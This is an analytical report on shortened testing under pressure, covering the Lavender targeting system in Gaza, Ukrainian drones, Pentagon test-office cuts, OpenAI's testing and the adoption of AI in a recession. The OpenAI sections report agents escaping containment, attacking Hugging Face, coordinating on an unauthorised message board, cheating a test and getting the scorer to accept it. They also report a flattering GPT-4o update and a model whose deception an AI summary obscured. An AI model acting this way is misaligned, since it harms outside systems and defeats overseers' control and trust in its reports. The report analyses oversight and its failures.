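The definition of a Hamas operative was loose. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said its training data included civil defence workers. If the staff who checked the sample used the same definition, they would have counted some civilians as correctly identified operatives.

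If the 90% figure had held for the whole list, 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it would have been listed by mistake. That isn't an estimate of wrongful deaths, because the army didn't bomb everyone on the list. The officers disagreed about timing. One said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, so it would have ended at about the time the army approved wide use of Lavender. Another said the army began tracking everyone on the list a few weeks later. The number of strikes that relied on the program is therefore unknown.

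### The army's denial and later reporting

The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024) reproduces the full denial by the Israel Defense Forces (IDF). The IDF called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether a person is one. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. In a separate account of its data tools, the IDF says a commander makes the final decision after considering legal and operational advice.

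Parts of the denial are consistent with the officers' accounts, since staff under pressure can cut a required check to 20 seconds. The claim that the army doesn't use AI to predict who is a militant is harder to believe. +972 Magazine obtained footage of a 2023 lecture by the head of the AI centre at Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit. The speaker described a system that ranked people by their similarity to known militants, and said the army had used it to find Hamas missile commanders in 2021. The speaker also stressed that people made the final decisions.

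Outside researchers haven't settled the dispute. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) concluded that four digital tools the Israeli army was using in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, by an analyst at the British defence think tank RUSI, judged that the army had used AI more for speed than for accuracy, but added that nobody could fully verify the reports without access to the army's systems.

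In September 2026 Abraham and co-director Rachel Szor released NAZA, a documentary named after the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. It draws on 24 anonymous Israeli military and intelligence personnel, according to Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026). That is four times as many sources as in the 2024 investigation, but the film doesn't independently confirm the earlier findings, because Abraham worked on both.

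The IDF first replied that nobody could verify whether the film's witnesses had served in the army. Two weeks later, i24NEWS's *IDF* (2026) reported a military official's claim that targeting has seven stages and that the witnesses had all served in the first. This claim is hard to reconcile with the first reply, but it raises a serious point, since an intelligence officer might not know about later checks. It is a less convincing answer to the 2024 article, because at least two of that article's sources said they had served in target operation rooms, which were probably closer to the decision to strike.

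The army then issued a detailed rebuttal. According to *NAZA used Gaza war evidence from staff not fully qualified to testify* (Shapiro, 2026), the army said AI had never independently selected targets. That claim would be true even if officers approved a program's suggestions in 20 seconds.

It is also unclear how much the software increased the number of strikes. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that the army's older procedures couldn't have sustained the bombing. About 48 hours into the war, the chief of staff reportedly told the cabinet that the air force had struck 1,500 targets and that the army didn't have 5,000 approved ones. By day 35 the army had announced 15,000 strikes. These figures imply about 750 a day at first and about 410 afterwards. Lavender can't explain the opening pace if its wide use began two weeks later,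 though it may have kept the army from running out of targets. A separate program, the Gospel, marked buildings, and the totals don't show how many targets came from each program.

### Limits on civilian deaths were a separate decision

The army also reportedly changed how many civilians it was willing to kill in a strike. Commanders and military lawyers set such limits, so even a perfectly accurate program would not change them. Two officers told +972 Magazine that in the first weeks the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, when it had previously allowed none. B. said the limit started at 15, fell to five and later rose again. NAZA contains similar claims, including that commanders approved one strike they expected to kill about 500 civilians. The IDF denies that it used fixed limits or ever authorised a strike expected to kill anywhere near 500.

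As an illustration using the reported figures, not an estimate, suppose the army carries out 100 strikes under a limit of 15 civilian deaths per strike. Each strike kills 15 civilians besides the target, and the program wrongly identified ten of the targets. Perfect identification would prevent those ten strikes and save 160 people. Lowering the limit to five would force the army to cancel the strikes or wait until fewer people were at home, which would save at least 1,000.

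Software still matters, because a longer list of targets means more strikes under any limit. The officers said fixed limits also saved time, so the demand for more targets may have weakened both checks. Ben Daniel notes that Gaza's Health Ministry had recorded more than 72,000 deaths by February 2026. Nobody has published a count of how many resulted from Lavender's errors, the looser limits or other decisions.

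### Testing drones at the front in Ukraine

Ukraine has openly shortened its approval process for new weapons. Russian jamming and changes in tactics can make a drone obsolete within months, so a drone that goes through a long trial may no longer work by the time it is approved. During the war, the defence ministry has let drones enter service through a simplified procedure that takes weeks or months, whereas full peacetime trials could take years. Manufacturers still have to show that a drone meets its stated specifications. Volunteers and military units have also bought many drones directly.

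Some testing has moved to the battlefield. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Brave1, a government body that supports Ukrainian defence companies, was inviting foreign manufacturers to test their weapons at the front. The manufacturer sends its product, trains soldiers online and receives reports on its performance.

AI guidance in small attack drones mostly handles the end of the flight. A pilot selects a target on a screen, and the software keeps the drone on course if jamming cuts the radio link. Kateryna Bondar estimated in a 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, that the software raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. The comparison isn't a controlled trial, and better crews may have received the software first. But even if the improvement were half as large, delaying the software for months would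 mean far fewer hits.

Feedback from the front can replace some testing, because pilots notice when a drone misses and have good reason to tell the manufacturer. This feedback works well for common faults that worsen the pilots' own results. A fault that affects one flight in five has an 89% chance of appearing within ten flights, but one that affects one flight in 1,000 has only a 1% chance.

Mistaken identity is harder to detect. If the software switches from tracking a military lorry to tracking a civilian van after the video link fails, the pilot may never learn what the drone hit. Ukraine has published little about how often its guidance software makes such errors. The main protection is that a pilot still chooses the target, the step that Lavender reportedly took over in Gaza.

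### The Pentagon's test office

The US Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees how the armed forces test weapons in realistic conditions. Congress created the office in 1983 after scandals that included M16 rifles malfunctioning in Vietnam. On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel, and to end its contractor support within a week.

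Hegseth gave his reasons for the cuts in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025). He said a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that hindered the rapid deployment of weapons, and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. He didn't mention a war or an emergency, so the order shows that officials may cut checks to gain speed and save money even without a crisis.

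Sources disagree on how many civilian posts the Pentagon's testing office had before the order, but by any of the counts below, it lost more than 60% of them and later regained some. The staffing figures in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit for Congress, add up to 89 authorized civilian posts before the order, 30 just afterwards and 45 by January 2026. A letter from members of Congress, released by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), cites the same audit for a starting figure of 126. An official quoted in Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) counted 82 civilians.

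The office oversaw 265 weapons programs in the 2024 fiscal year but only 173 in 2025, though the auditors found several reasons for the drop. They also found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and sometimes lacked the expertise to oversee their programs. For about two months, staff couldn't use the central store of test data because a contractor managed it. The GAO acknowledged that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, but warned that troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults. This warning is a judgement about risk and doesn't show that a faulty weapon has reached them. If one does, the missing records will make it harder to tell whether the cuts were to blame.

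Outsiders can also see less of the office's work. By July 31, 2026, the department had removed all of the office's unclassified annual reports from its website, according to the letter. By May 2026, the office had also missed the deadline for a report Congress had requested on how the cuts affected testing, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

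Officials had ways to save time other than removing the people who review test results, which shortens only the review. Finding faults early can shorten the whole project. In December 2025 the GAO recommended involving testers earlier, testing in repeated rounds and getting users' views throughout development. The department fully accepted seven of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted five, but by August 2026 it had acted on none of them, according to the letter.

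### The January 2026 AI strategy

In the January 9 AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, Secretary Pete Hegseth told staff to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

AI researchers use "alignment" to mean that a system does what people intend. Hegseth didn't define the word, estimate the risks of delay or misalignment, or distinguish between systems. The strategy covers both office software and AI agents for the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. A delay or a fault would have different consequences in each.

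Hegseth's order is ambiguous about testing. He told staff to remove "blockers to" several activities, including test and evaluation. Taken literally, this would make testing easier. But the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", and the word "other" implies that testing is one of the obstacles.

Staff must weigh risks "as if we were at war", and a new board can waive any requirement that isn't set by law. The board can therefore waive tests the department has imposed on itself, but not those Congress has required. The 2025 order made the same distinction when it eliminated the test office's non-statutory work.

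The strategy also calls for the latest commercial AI models to be in use within 30 days of their public release. The deadline therefore depends on when a supplier launches its product, often in a race with other developers, regardless of how long the military needs to test it. The FDA's experience suggests that the last checks before such a deadline are the most at risk. Managers must report deployment speed monthly, and the department will also measure how much people use AI systems and how the systems affect missions. The unclassified strategy requires no equivalent measure of errors, so a manager who skips a useful test may look more successful until something goes wrong.

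Hegseth also ordered that new AI contracts allow "any lawful use", which would remove suppliers' own restrictions. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, and the department responded by labelling it a supply-chain risk. Supplier bans can't replace military testing, but without them the remaining protections are the law, which often exempts military AI from civilian rules, and department policies, which the new board may be able to waive.

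These documents show what leaders asked for. They don't show how many tests staff have shortened or waived since.

### When delay costs lives

A soldier who needs a drone that can resist jamming may die while engineers are still testing it. An army that tests for longer than its enemy may fight with worse weapons. Both are good reasons to shorten some tests, but a test is still worth doing if it prevents more harm than the delay causes.

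The answer can depend on whose deaths count. Suppose a targeting tool would save ten of an army's soldiers each month, and a one-month test would prevent faults that would otherwise kill four soldiers and 15 civilians. (These numbers are inventions.)

| | Deaths prevented by the test | Deaths caused by the delay | Net effect of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting only the army's soldiers | 4 | 10 | 6 more deaths |
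| Counting everyone | 19 | 10 | 9 fewer deaths |

A commander who considers only the army's own losses will skip this test, even though running it would save lives overall. A drug regulator faces less of this conflict, because the patients who gain from early approval often also risk the side effects.

Ukraine has a good case for short tests of whether a drone flies and hits its target. The benefit is immediate, old test results become less useful as the enemy adapts, and the soldiers who need the drones suffer most when the drones fail. The case for short tests is weaker for software that could mistake a civilian for a soldier.

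The officers' own accounts undermine the case for 20-second reviews in Gaza. One called the junior militants "garbage targets", and another said they weren't worth an officer's time to verify. If a strike would achieve so little, the army would have lost little by waiting to check the target. It could have limited its strikes to the people its staff had time to investigate. Its best reply would be that thousands of small strikes together protected Israeli soldiers, but it would need evidence that the strikes had to happen within days. Palestinian civilians bore nearly all the risk of a mistake and had no say in the decision.

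For the United States, the case for shorter testing depends on the system. Defences against drones that are already attacking troops may justify a short test. A general lead over rival militaries is less urgent. Spending a few weeks testing one model would barely reduce that lead, though long delays to every model could erode it. American troops would suffer much of the harm from an unreliable weapon, as they did with the M16, while foreign civilians would suffer more of the harm from a targeting error.

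Some of the reported changes in Gaza were temporary. +972 Magazine's sources said in 2024 that the army had stopped mass-producing junior targets for strikes on homes, partly because of American pressure and partly because so many homes were already damaged or destroyed. By contrast, neither of Hegseth's orders includes an end date or a condition for restoring the checks.

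## Testing and pauses at AI companies, 2024 to 2026

The Pentagon's 30-day deadline for adopting new commercial models adds to the pressure AI companies already put on one another. A company has a reason to shorten its tests because it may lose customers to a rival if it releases a model late, but a serious accident gives it a reason to test for longer. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has faced both pressures since 2024.

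### One week for GPT-4o and days for o3

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and speech, on May 13, 2024. Two months later the Washington Post, citing three unnamed people, reported that staff had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into one week to meet the launch date. One of them said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful but said it hadn't cut corners and had held back some features for more safety work.

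Other tests took much longer. OpenAI's published safety assessment of GPT-4o describes more than 100 outside testers who worked from early March until late June, starting about ten weeks before the launch and ending six weeks after it. Both accounts can be true, because the single week applied only to the tests for catastrophic risks, but those are the tests where missing a problem would do the most damage.

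In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, reported that staff and outside groups now had days to do work that had once taken months. Testers had six months with GPT-4, released in 2023, while some testers of o3, a later model, had less than a week. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months.

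OpenAI answered that automated tests had made its work faster and that it still tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks. A former employee also criticised the company for testing early versions of a model and then releasing a different version. OpenAI called the versions basically identical. It later told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that outside testers of o3 had received both early versions and the final candidates. One of those testers was METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, which wrote that it had done its testing in a relatively short time.

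The reports are good evidence that testers had less time with particular models, but weaker evidence that OpenAI did less testing overall. By 2025 the company was releasing several models a year, and testers could reuse much of what they had built for the previous model.

### What automated tests can replace

A short automated test can be better than a long manual one. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in one out of 10,000 conversations. A person who tries 100 conversations has a 1% chance of seeing it. A program that runs 30,000 conversations overnight has a 95% chance of finding at least one case.

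The program also has to recognise the dangerous advice when it appears, and somebody must have thought to look for it. OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. According to its account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update did well in automated tests and in a trial with a small group of users, but some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no test for flattery, so it relied on the good results and released the update. It began withdrawing the update three days later.

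In this case, people noticed a problem that the automated tests had missed, and managers overruled them. There is no evidence that competition caused that decision. But the case shows why OpenAI's reply to the Financial Times is incomplete. Automated tests save time on known dangers, but the GPT-4 tester was describing dangers that people discovered by spending two months with the model.

### The code red

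On December 1, 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. Google had released a strong new model, Gemini 3, two weeks earlier. Altman told them to focus on making ChatGPT faster, more reliable and more personal, and postponed work on advertising and on shopping and health agents.

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days later. Fidji Simo, who runs its products, said that the code red had helped but wasn't the reason for the release date, and that the model had been in development for months. That is plausible, since ten days is too short to change much about a model. OpenAI could have cut final checks in that time, but press reports on the memo describe no cuts to testing. The code red therefore provides almost no evidence about safety, though it is good evidence of how strongly a rival's launch can affect a company's priorities.

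### Crises that punish delay and crises that expose a fault

The release of Gemini 3 increased what OpenAI stood to lose by waiting, but gave no new evidence about the dangers of OpenAI's own models. An accident gives a company evidence of danger without increasing what it loses by waiting. In an example with invented numbers, a company is deciding whether to spend a month on a test that would catch half of all serious faults, and a serious fault would do $2 billion of harm.

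| | Cost of a month's delay | Chance of a serious fault | Harm the test is expected to prevent | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | $30m | 4% | $40m | Test |
| After a rival's launch | $60m | 4% | $40m | Skip the test |
| After an accident as well | $60m | 10% | $100m | Test |

The rival's launch is a crisis in which delay hurts the company, as Russian jamming is for a Ukrainian drone maker. When the accident exposes a fault, the company concludes that the danger was greater than it had thought, as the FDA did when it brought back its review after a flood of bad antibody tests.

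The company in the table counts all of the harm. If other people would suffer three-quarters of it and the company ignores their losses, the test is worth only $25m to the company even after the accident, so it skips the test. An accident may therefore change little unless courts, customers or regulators make the company pay.

Some crises give AI companies reasons both to make their models safer and to hurry. After its own accident in July 2026, OpenAI argued that defenders had only a brief period to use advanced AI to repair weak computer systems before attackers had it too.

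### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. It had reduced some of their safeguards to measure their full abilities, and ran them as agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that they got past these controls and compromised both Hugging Face's systems and OpenAI's own research systems.

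METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated one week of this activity, from July 7 to 13. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on the test, and they then worked together for days to make the scoring program accept their cheating. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

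Haste isn't known to have caused the break-in. It happened during an OpenAI safety test, which a company in a hurry might skip. The test had flaws. METR estimated that 30% to 40% of the programs the agents had to attack could not be broken in the intended way, which may have encouraged them to cheat.

A longer test before release would not have helped either. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the incident happened long before any release, so outsiders who saw only the finished model could not have caught it. Apollo's business is testing AI models, so it would benefit from wider access, but the timing supports its argument. OpenAI lacked reliable containment during development, so more testing would have given the agents more chances to escape.

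According to METR's summary, reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which did not pay them. Their remit excluded the earlier incidents, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems and the company's planned remedies. They also couldn't run the main model involved because OpenAI had restricted access to it.

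With so little time, the investigators relied on OpenAI's models to read the agents' records. METR found that one of the resulting summaries was substantially misleading because it didn't make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. Automated review made the work possible in six days, but a person had to notice what it got wrong, as with the GPT-4o update.

### Two pauses and a second escape

On August 18 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. The pause covered the company's largest planned run of this kind, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

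The break-in was only one of the reasons. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cites early signs that a model called Astra might reach the "Critical" cybersecurity level in the company's safety rules. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI confirmed the rating on September 1. Its rules required stronger safeguards at that level, so it would have had to slow down somewhat even without the break-in.

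By September 9, OpenAI had tightened its containment and required an alignment test before staff could use Astra widely (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). Eleven days later, another model escaped containment and gained limited internet access through a gap in network traffic filtering, and OpenAI's emergency stop failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1.

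The second escape shows that a month of repairs had not fixed every weakness. But OpenAI's monitors detected it, which suggests that the company was better at detecting problems than at preventing them.

OpenAI set out its new rules in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) summarises them:

- Models train without live internet access, and teams of models regularly try to break out so that staff can find the gaps.
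- Monitors watch everything the most advanced research models do.
- A central system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and output also stops if that system fails.
- A model must pass a safety review before staff use it and another before the public does.

The rule that output stops when the control system fails is a sensible response to a broken emergency stop. OpenAI also said it had held back some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, until they met its standards. This is the most direct sign that the accidents lengthened testing before release. The two pauses are weaker evidence because they stopped training, and the second also stopped evaluation.

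OpenAI also wants a safety case before it continues any advanced reinforcement learning run. A safety case, as used in aviation and nuclear power, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate. Requiring one reverses the usual burden of proof, since the absence of a known problem is not enough to justify more training. For now this is mostly an ambition. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, offers initial guidelines and calls safety cases "an aspirational north star".

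### Assessors inside the company

On September 12 Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like" access to OpenAI's systems, following a similar promise from OpenAI's rival Anthropic (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Competition can therefore also strengthen safety checks, at least when the public is watching.

In November OpenAI signed agreements with the research organisations Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The table draws on the terms Mowshowitz quotes and on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

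| Assessor | What it will examine | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Whether models try to undermine oversight, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months. It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | It sets its own priorities within that run |
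| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December. It can't publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

This is more access than outsiders had before, when they often saw a model only shortly before release, but it is less than Altman promised. Transluce writes that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety group called Nightingale, objects that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to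 deepen the arrangement.

OpenAI can also ask for redactions of confidential information. Apollo and Transluce may explain publicly how such limits affected their conclusions, and Transluce will list the access it requested and what OpenAI refused. These disclosures help readers tell a clean result from an incomplete one. The ban on publishing results about internal models is harder to defend after July, because the models that broke out were unreleased. Transluce's full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least someone with authority over the company will see them.

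### A lawsuit and doubts among staff

California's attorney general sued OpenAI in San Francisco on November 16, the day the company announced the assessors. The state alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents, according to Radar Digital's *California sues OpenAI over safety failures in AI agent tests* (2026).

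No court has yet ruled on these claims. The two counts may also define incidents differently, since an agent briefly reaching a blocked website is much less serious than one breaking into another company. But the gap shows how little outsiders could learn from voluntary disclosure. If California gets the court order and penalties it seeks, OpenAI will bear more of the cost of an unsafe test and will be less free to drop its new safeguards.

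Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources and reported that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold models back.

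Two dozen sources can't show how common these doubts are among thousands of employees, and worried people may be more willing to talk to a reporter. Still, these sources know about models that outsiders can't examine. Anthropic's answer also shows a weakness in relying on checks before release. If a company decides a model is too dangerous to sell but lets its own staff use it, the final review never happens, even though much of the danger remains.

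### How to tell whether the new checks last and work

Companies have not yet faced much pressure to shorten the new checks. OpenAI says that pausing hurt its competitive position, and on November 30 it proposed that all leading developers should have to show that their safeguards work before building models beyond agreed limits. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an analysis by the site ai-today.org, notes that the proposal doesn't specify the first limit or the evidence a developer would need to pass it. Without a binding agreement, or a law such as the bills now before Congress propose, each company can relax its own rules.

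OpenAI's 2025 safety rules explicitly allowed it to loosen its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones, provided it announced the change and judged that the overall risk would not rise meaningfully. OpenAI began rewriting these rules in August 2026. If the new rules keep this exception, the company could still weaken its checks the next time a crisis puts slower developers at a disadvantage.

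The next strong model from a rival will be the best test of whether the checks last. If OpenAI still completes its safety reviews, publishes any exceptions and gives Transluce the broader access planned for early 2027, the checks will have survived the kind of pressure that produced the code red. They could also weaken more slowly, as memories of past accidents fade. If the company in the example above has no accidents for two years and its estimate of the danger drifts back from 10% to 4%, it will drop the test again, even if the real danger hasn't changed. Hegseth's cuts to the Pentagon's test office came four decades after the scandals that had led Congress to create it.

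It is harder to judge whether the checks work, because the number of recorded incidents also depends on how many the company notices. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that escapes fall from 100 a year to 60 while better monitors raise the share that OpenAI notices from 30% to 90%. Recorded escapes would rise from 30 to 54, so the company would look more dangerous even though it had become safer. A company that stopped looking for escapes would record fewer of them and appear to improve.

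Outside assessors could avoid this problem by staging escape attempts without warning the staff who run the monitors, then publishing how many the monitors caught. A monitor that caught all 50 staged attempts could still plausibly miss nearly 6% of similar real ones, and lowering that figure to 0.6% would take about 500 staged attempts without a miss. The staged attempts would also have to resemble what a model would really do, which is difficult because the agents in July found methods that their designers hadn't foreseen.

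## How a recession would affect the adoption of AI

The United States hasn't had a recession since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so nobody has seen how one affects the adoption of modern AI. Any forecast has to start from earlier recessions and allow for how AI differs from older machines.

### An AI bust that makes AI cheap

NPR's *What if an AI bubble bursts — and that accelerates AI job losses?* (2026) describes an "AI double whammy", in which AI companies earn too little to justify their borrowing and spending, share prices collapse, and a recession follows. Employers would then cut costs by replacing workers with AI. Fierce competition between similar models could cause both the crash and the job losses, because it would force prices down, ruining investors and making AI cheaper for everyone else.

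An AI bust would damage the economy. NPR cites a J.P. Morgan analysis in which 42 AI-related companies accounted for about two-thirds of the rise in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, since early 2024. *The seeds of the next recession are being sown* (Pringle, 2026) reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that borrowers had issued $500 billion of AI-related debt so far in 2026. Michael Pearce, chief US economist at the consultancy Oxford Economics, lists this debt among the economy's weaknesses. He also argues that firms have barely begun to adjust their workforces to AI and will probably wait for a downturn to do it.

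Pearce doesn't expect that downturn soon, and forecasts strong growth in 2027. A New York Fed indicator based on interest rates put the chance of a recession before October 2027 at 12.4%. Since then, Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reported a small loss of jobs when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000. But unemployment fell to 4%, and one weak month is little evidence of a recession.

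The second blow is more doubtful. NPR relies on Jaimovich and Siu's figure of 88%, which measures when jobs were lost, not when firms automated, and firms usually buy less equipment in recessions. But the evidence on equipment mostly concerns things firms had to buy, and they can rent AI by the month.

### Renting AI instead of buying a machine

In the slump, the owner of the invented plant had to spend $4m and lose $0.6m of earnings before finding out whether the savings were worth $9m or $3m. Suppose an office manager can rent AI for $80,000 a month, with the same possible savings spread over five years. The manager will know after three months how well it works, and can then cancel. (These numbers are also inventions.)

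| | Machine for the plant | Rented AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cost at the start, including lost earnings | $4.6m | none |
| Rent | none | $80,000 a month |
| Savings if it works well | $9m | $150,000 a month |
| Savings if it works badly | $3m | $50,000 a month |
| Total loss if it works badly | $1.6m | $90,000 |

The manager might be able to learn the answer by waiting three months and watching other firms. Waiting would avoid a 50% chance of losing $90,000, an expected saving of $45,000. But it would also give up a 50% chance of earning $70,000 a month for those three months, an expected loss of $105,000. The manager should therefore start at once, unlike the plant owner, who did better by waiting.

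Weak demand also matters less if the supplier charges by use. When the office has a quarter less work, its savings fall by a quarter, but so does what it pays for the AI, so the AI still pays for itself on average. The plant owner lost money in the same situation because the price of the machine was fixed.

But renting also removes the best argument for automating in a slump, because a firm can set up rented software beside its old system without interrupting production. A recession should therefore delay rented AI less than machinery, but it would speed up adoption only if firms had another reason to hurry, such as pressure to cut wages or a fall in the price of AI.

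*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulated a labour market with 250 initial positions, where AI cost 70% of the human wage. Human employment fell by 12.2 workers. Making dismissals impossible reduced the fall to 5.0 but didn't prevent it, because employers could still give new openings to AI. Strict employment laws might therefore limit the damage, as Rabensteiner and Guschanski suggest they did in Europe after 2008. The simulated firms expanded by a quarter, though, which is the opposite of what happens in a recession.

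### The costs that remain

A firm that wants more than a chatbot has to connect the AI to its records, rewrite its procedures and train its staff. It may also owe severance pay to anyone it dismisses. If all this costs the office manager more than $120,000, and the money can't be recovered, waiting is again the better choice because it avoids that expense in the half of cases where the AI works badly.

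The manager could also try the AI on a small part of the work and put off the rest. Many firms seem to be at that stage. *Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area*, by Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues, uses surveys of about 6,000 firms in 12 countries. In December 2025, about 70% of firms used AI, but only 7% used it significantly. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of American businesses used AI over the following months. The European figure is probably higher partly because it includes firms that use AI very rarely.

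Price doesn't appear to be the main obstacle to adopting AI. Among European firms that used little or no AI, 25% blamed a lack of skills, 19% said it didn't work with their existing systems, and only 9% said it cost more than it was worth. A price war after a bust would therefore remove an obstacle that few firms mention, but it wouldn't fix the lack of skills or the incompatible systems.

Deep changes can also lower a firm's profits before raising them. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) reports this "J-curve" among companies that had built AI into their business processes. A firm that is already losing money may be unable to afford the dip. But staff with little work have time to learn a new system, so the retooling argument still applies to the reorganisation, even if it doesn't apply to the software. A few German firms seem to have used the pandemic in this way.

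NPR's scenario also assumes that AI stays cheap after the bust. If suppliers now charge less than their models cost to run, investors are covering the difference, and prices will rise when investors stop. At $110,000 a month, the AI in the example would cost more than the $100,000 it saves on average. A manager who had kept the office's staff could cancel the contract, but one who had dismissed them would have to pay the higher price or rehire, and would face a similar problem if the supplier closed.

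If AI companies' prices already cover their running costs and their losses come from building data centres, a bust could lower prices rather than raise them. New owners would buy the data centres cheaply from bankrupt companies and could afford to charge less. Users could also switch to models that anyone can download and run, which would limit how far a surviving supplier could raise its prices.

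### Do firms short of money adopt AI sooner?

The European survey is the best recent evidence on the link between firms' finances and their use of AI. After controlling for size, industry and country, firms that reported using internal funds were 8.7 percentage points more likely to use AI. The difference was 7.2 points for firms that used subsidised bank loans and 5.4 points for those that used ordinary bank loans. Ferrando and colleagues conclude that adoption depends heavily on a firm's financial strength, and that weaker firms may have to pass up profitable investments in AI.

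The conclusion is plausible but goes further than these figures support. They show where firms got their money, not how much they had or whether they were in trouble. A firm investing in many things will use more sources of finance and probably more AI, which could explain why all three differences are positive.

Lenders may make the problem worse. *Equity prices the opportunity, debt prices the risk* found that after new AI models came out, shareholders in the firms most exposed to generative AI gained, but those firms faced relatively higher borrowing costs. If that continued in a credit crisis, the firms with the most work to hand over to AI would find it especially hard to borrow the money to reorganise.

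However, Italian firms with less stable cash flow were more likely to innovate in AI, according to *Financial risk and technology shifting* (Bacchiocchi, Giombini and colleagues, 2026), which matched 28,000 firms to patent records from 2012 to 2019. The link was weaker for more mature technologies. This fits Crouzet and Eberly's argument that uncertainty can encourage experiments. But unstable cash flow isn't the same as a shortage of cash, and patenting an AI method is very different from renting a chatbot to answer customers.

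Firms under strain may also adopt AI without changing much. The literature review in *Forecasting financial distress in dynamic environments* (2025) concludes that small firms and those with few resources often adopt it superficially and gain little. In a recession, a survey that counted every subscription could therefore show rapid adoption while most work stayed the same, as happened with German firms' webcams in 2020.

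None of these studies followed firms through a sudden loss of customers or credit to see whether they adopted AI faster than similar firms. The evidence suggests well-funded firms would lead in deep adoption, but it can't show whether adoption overall would speed up.

### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

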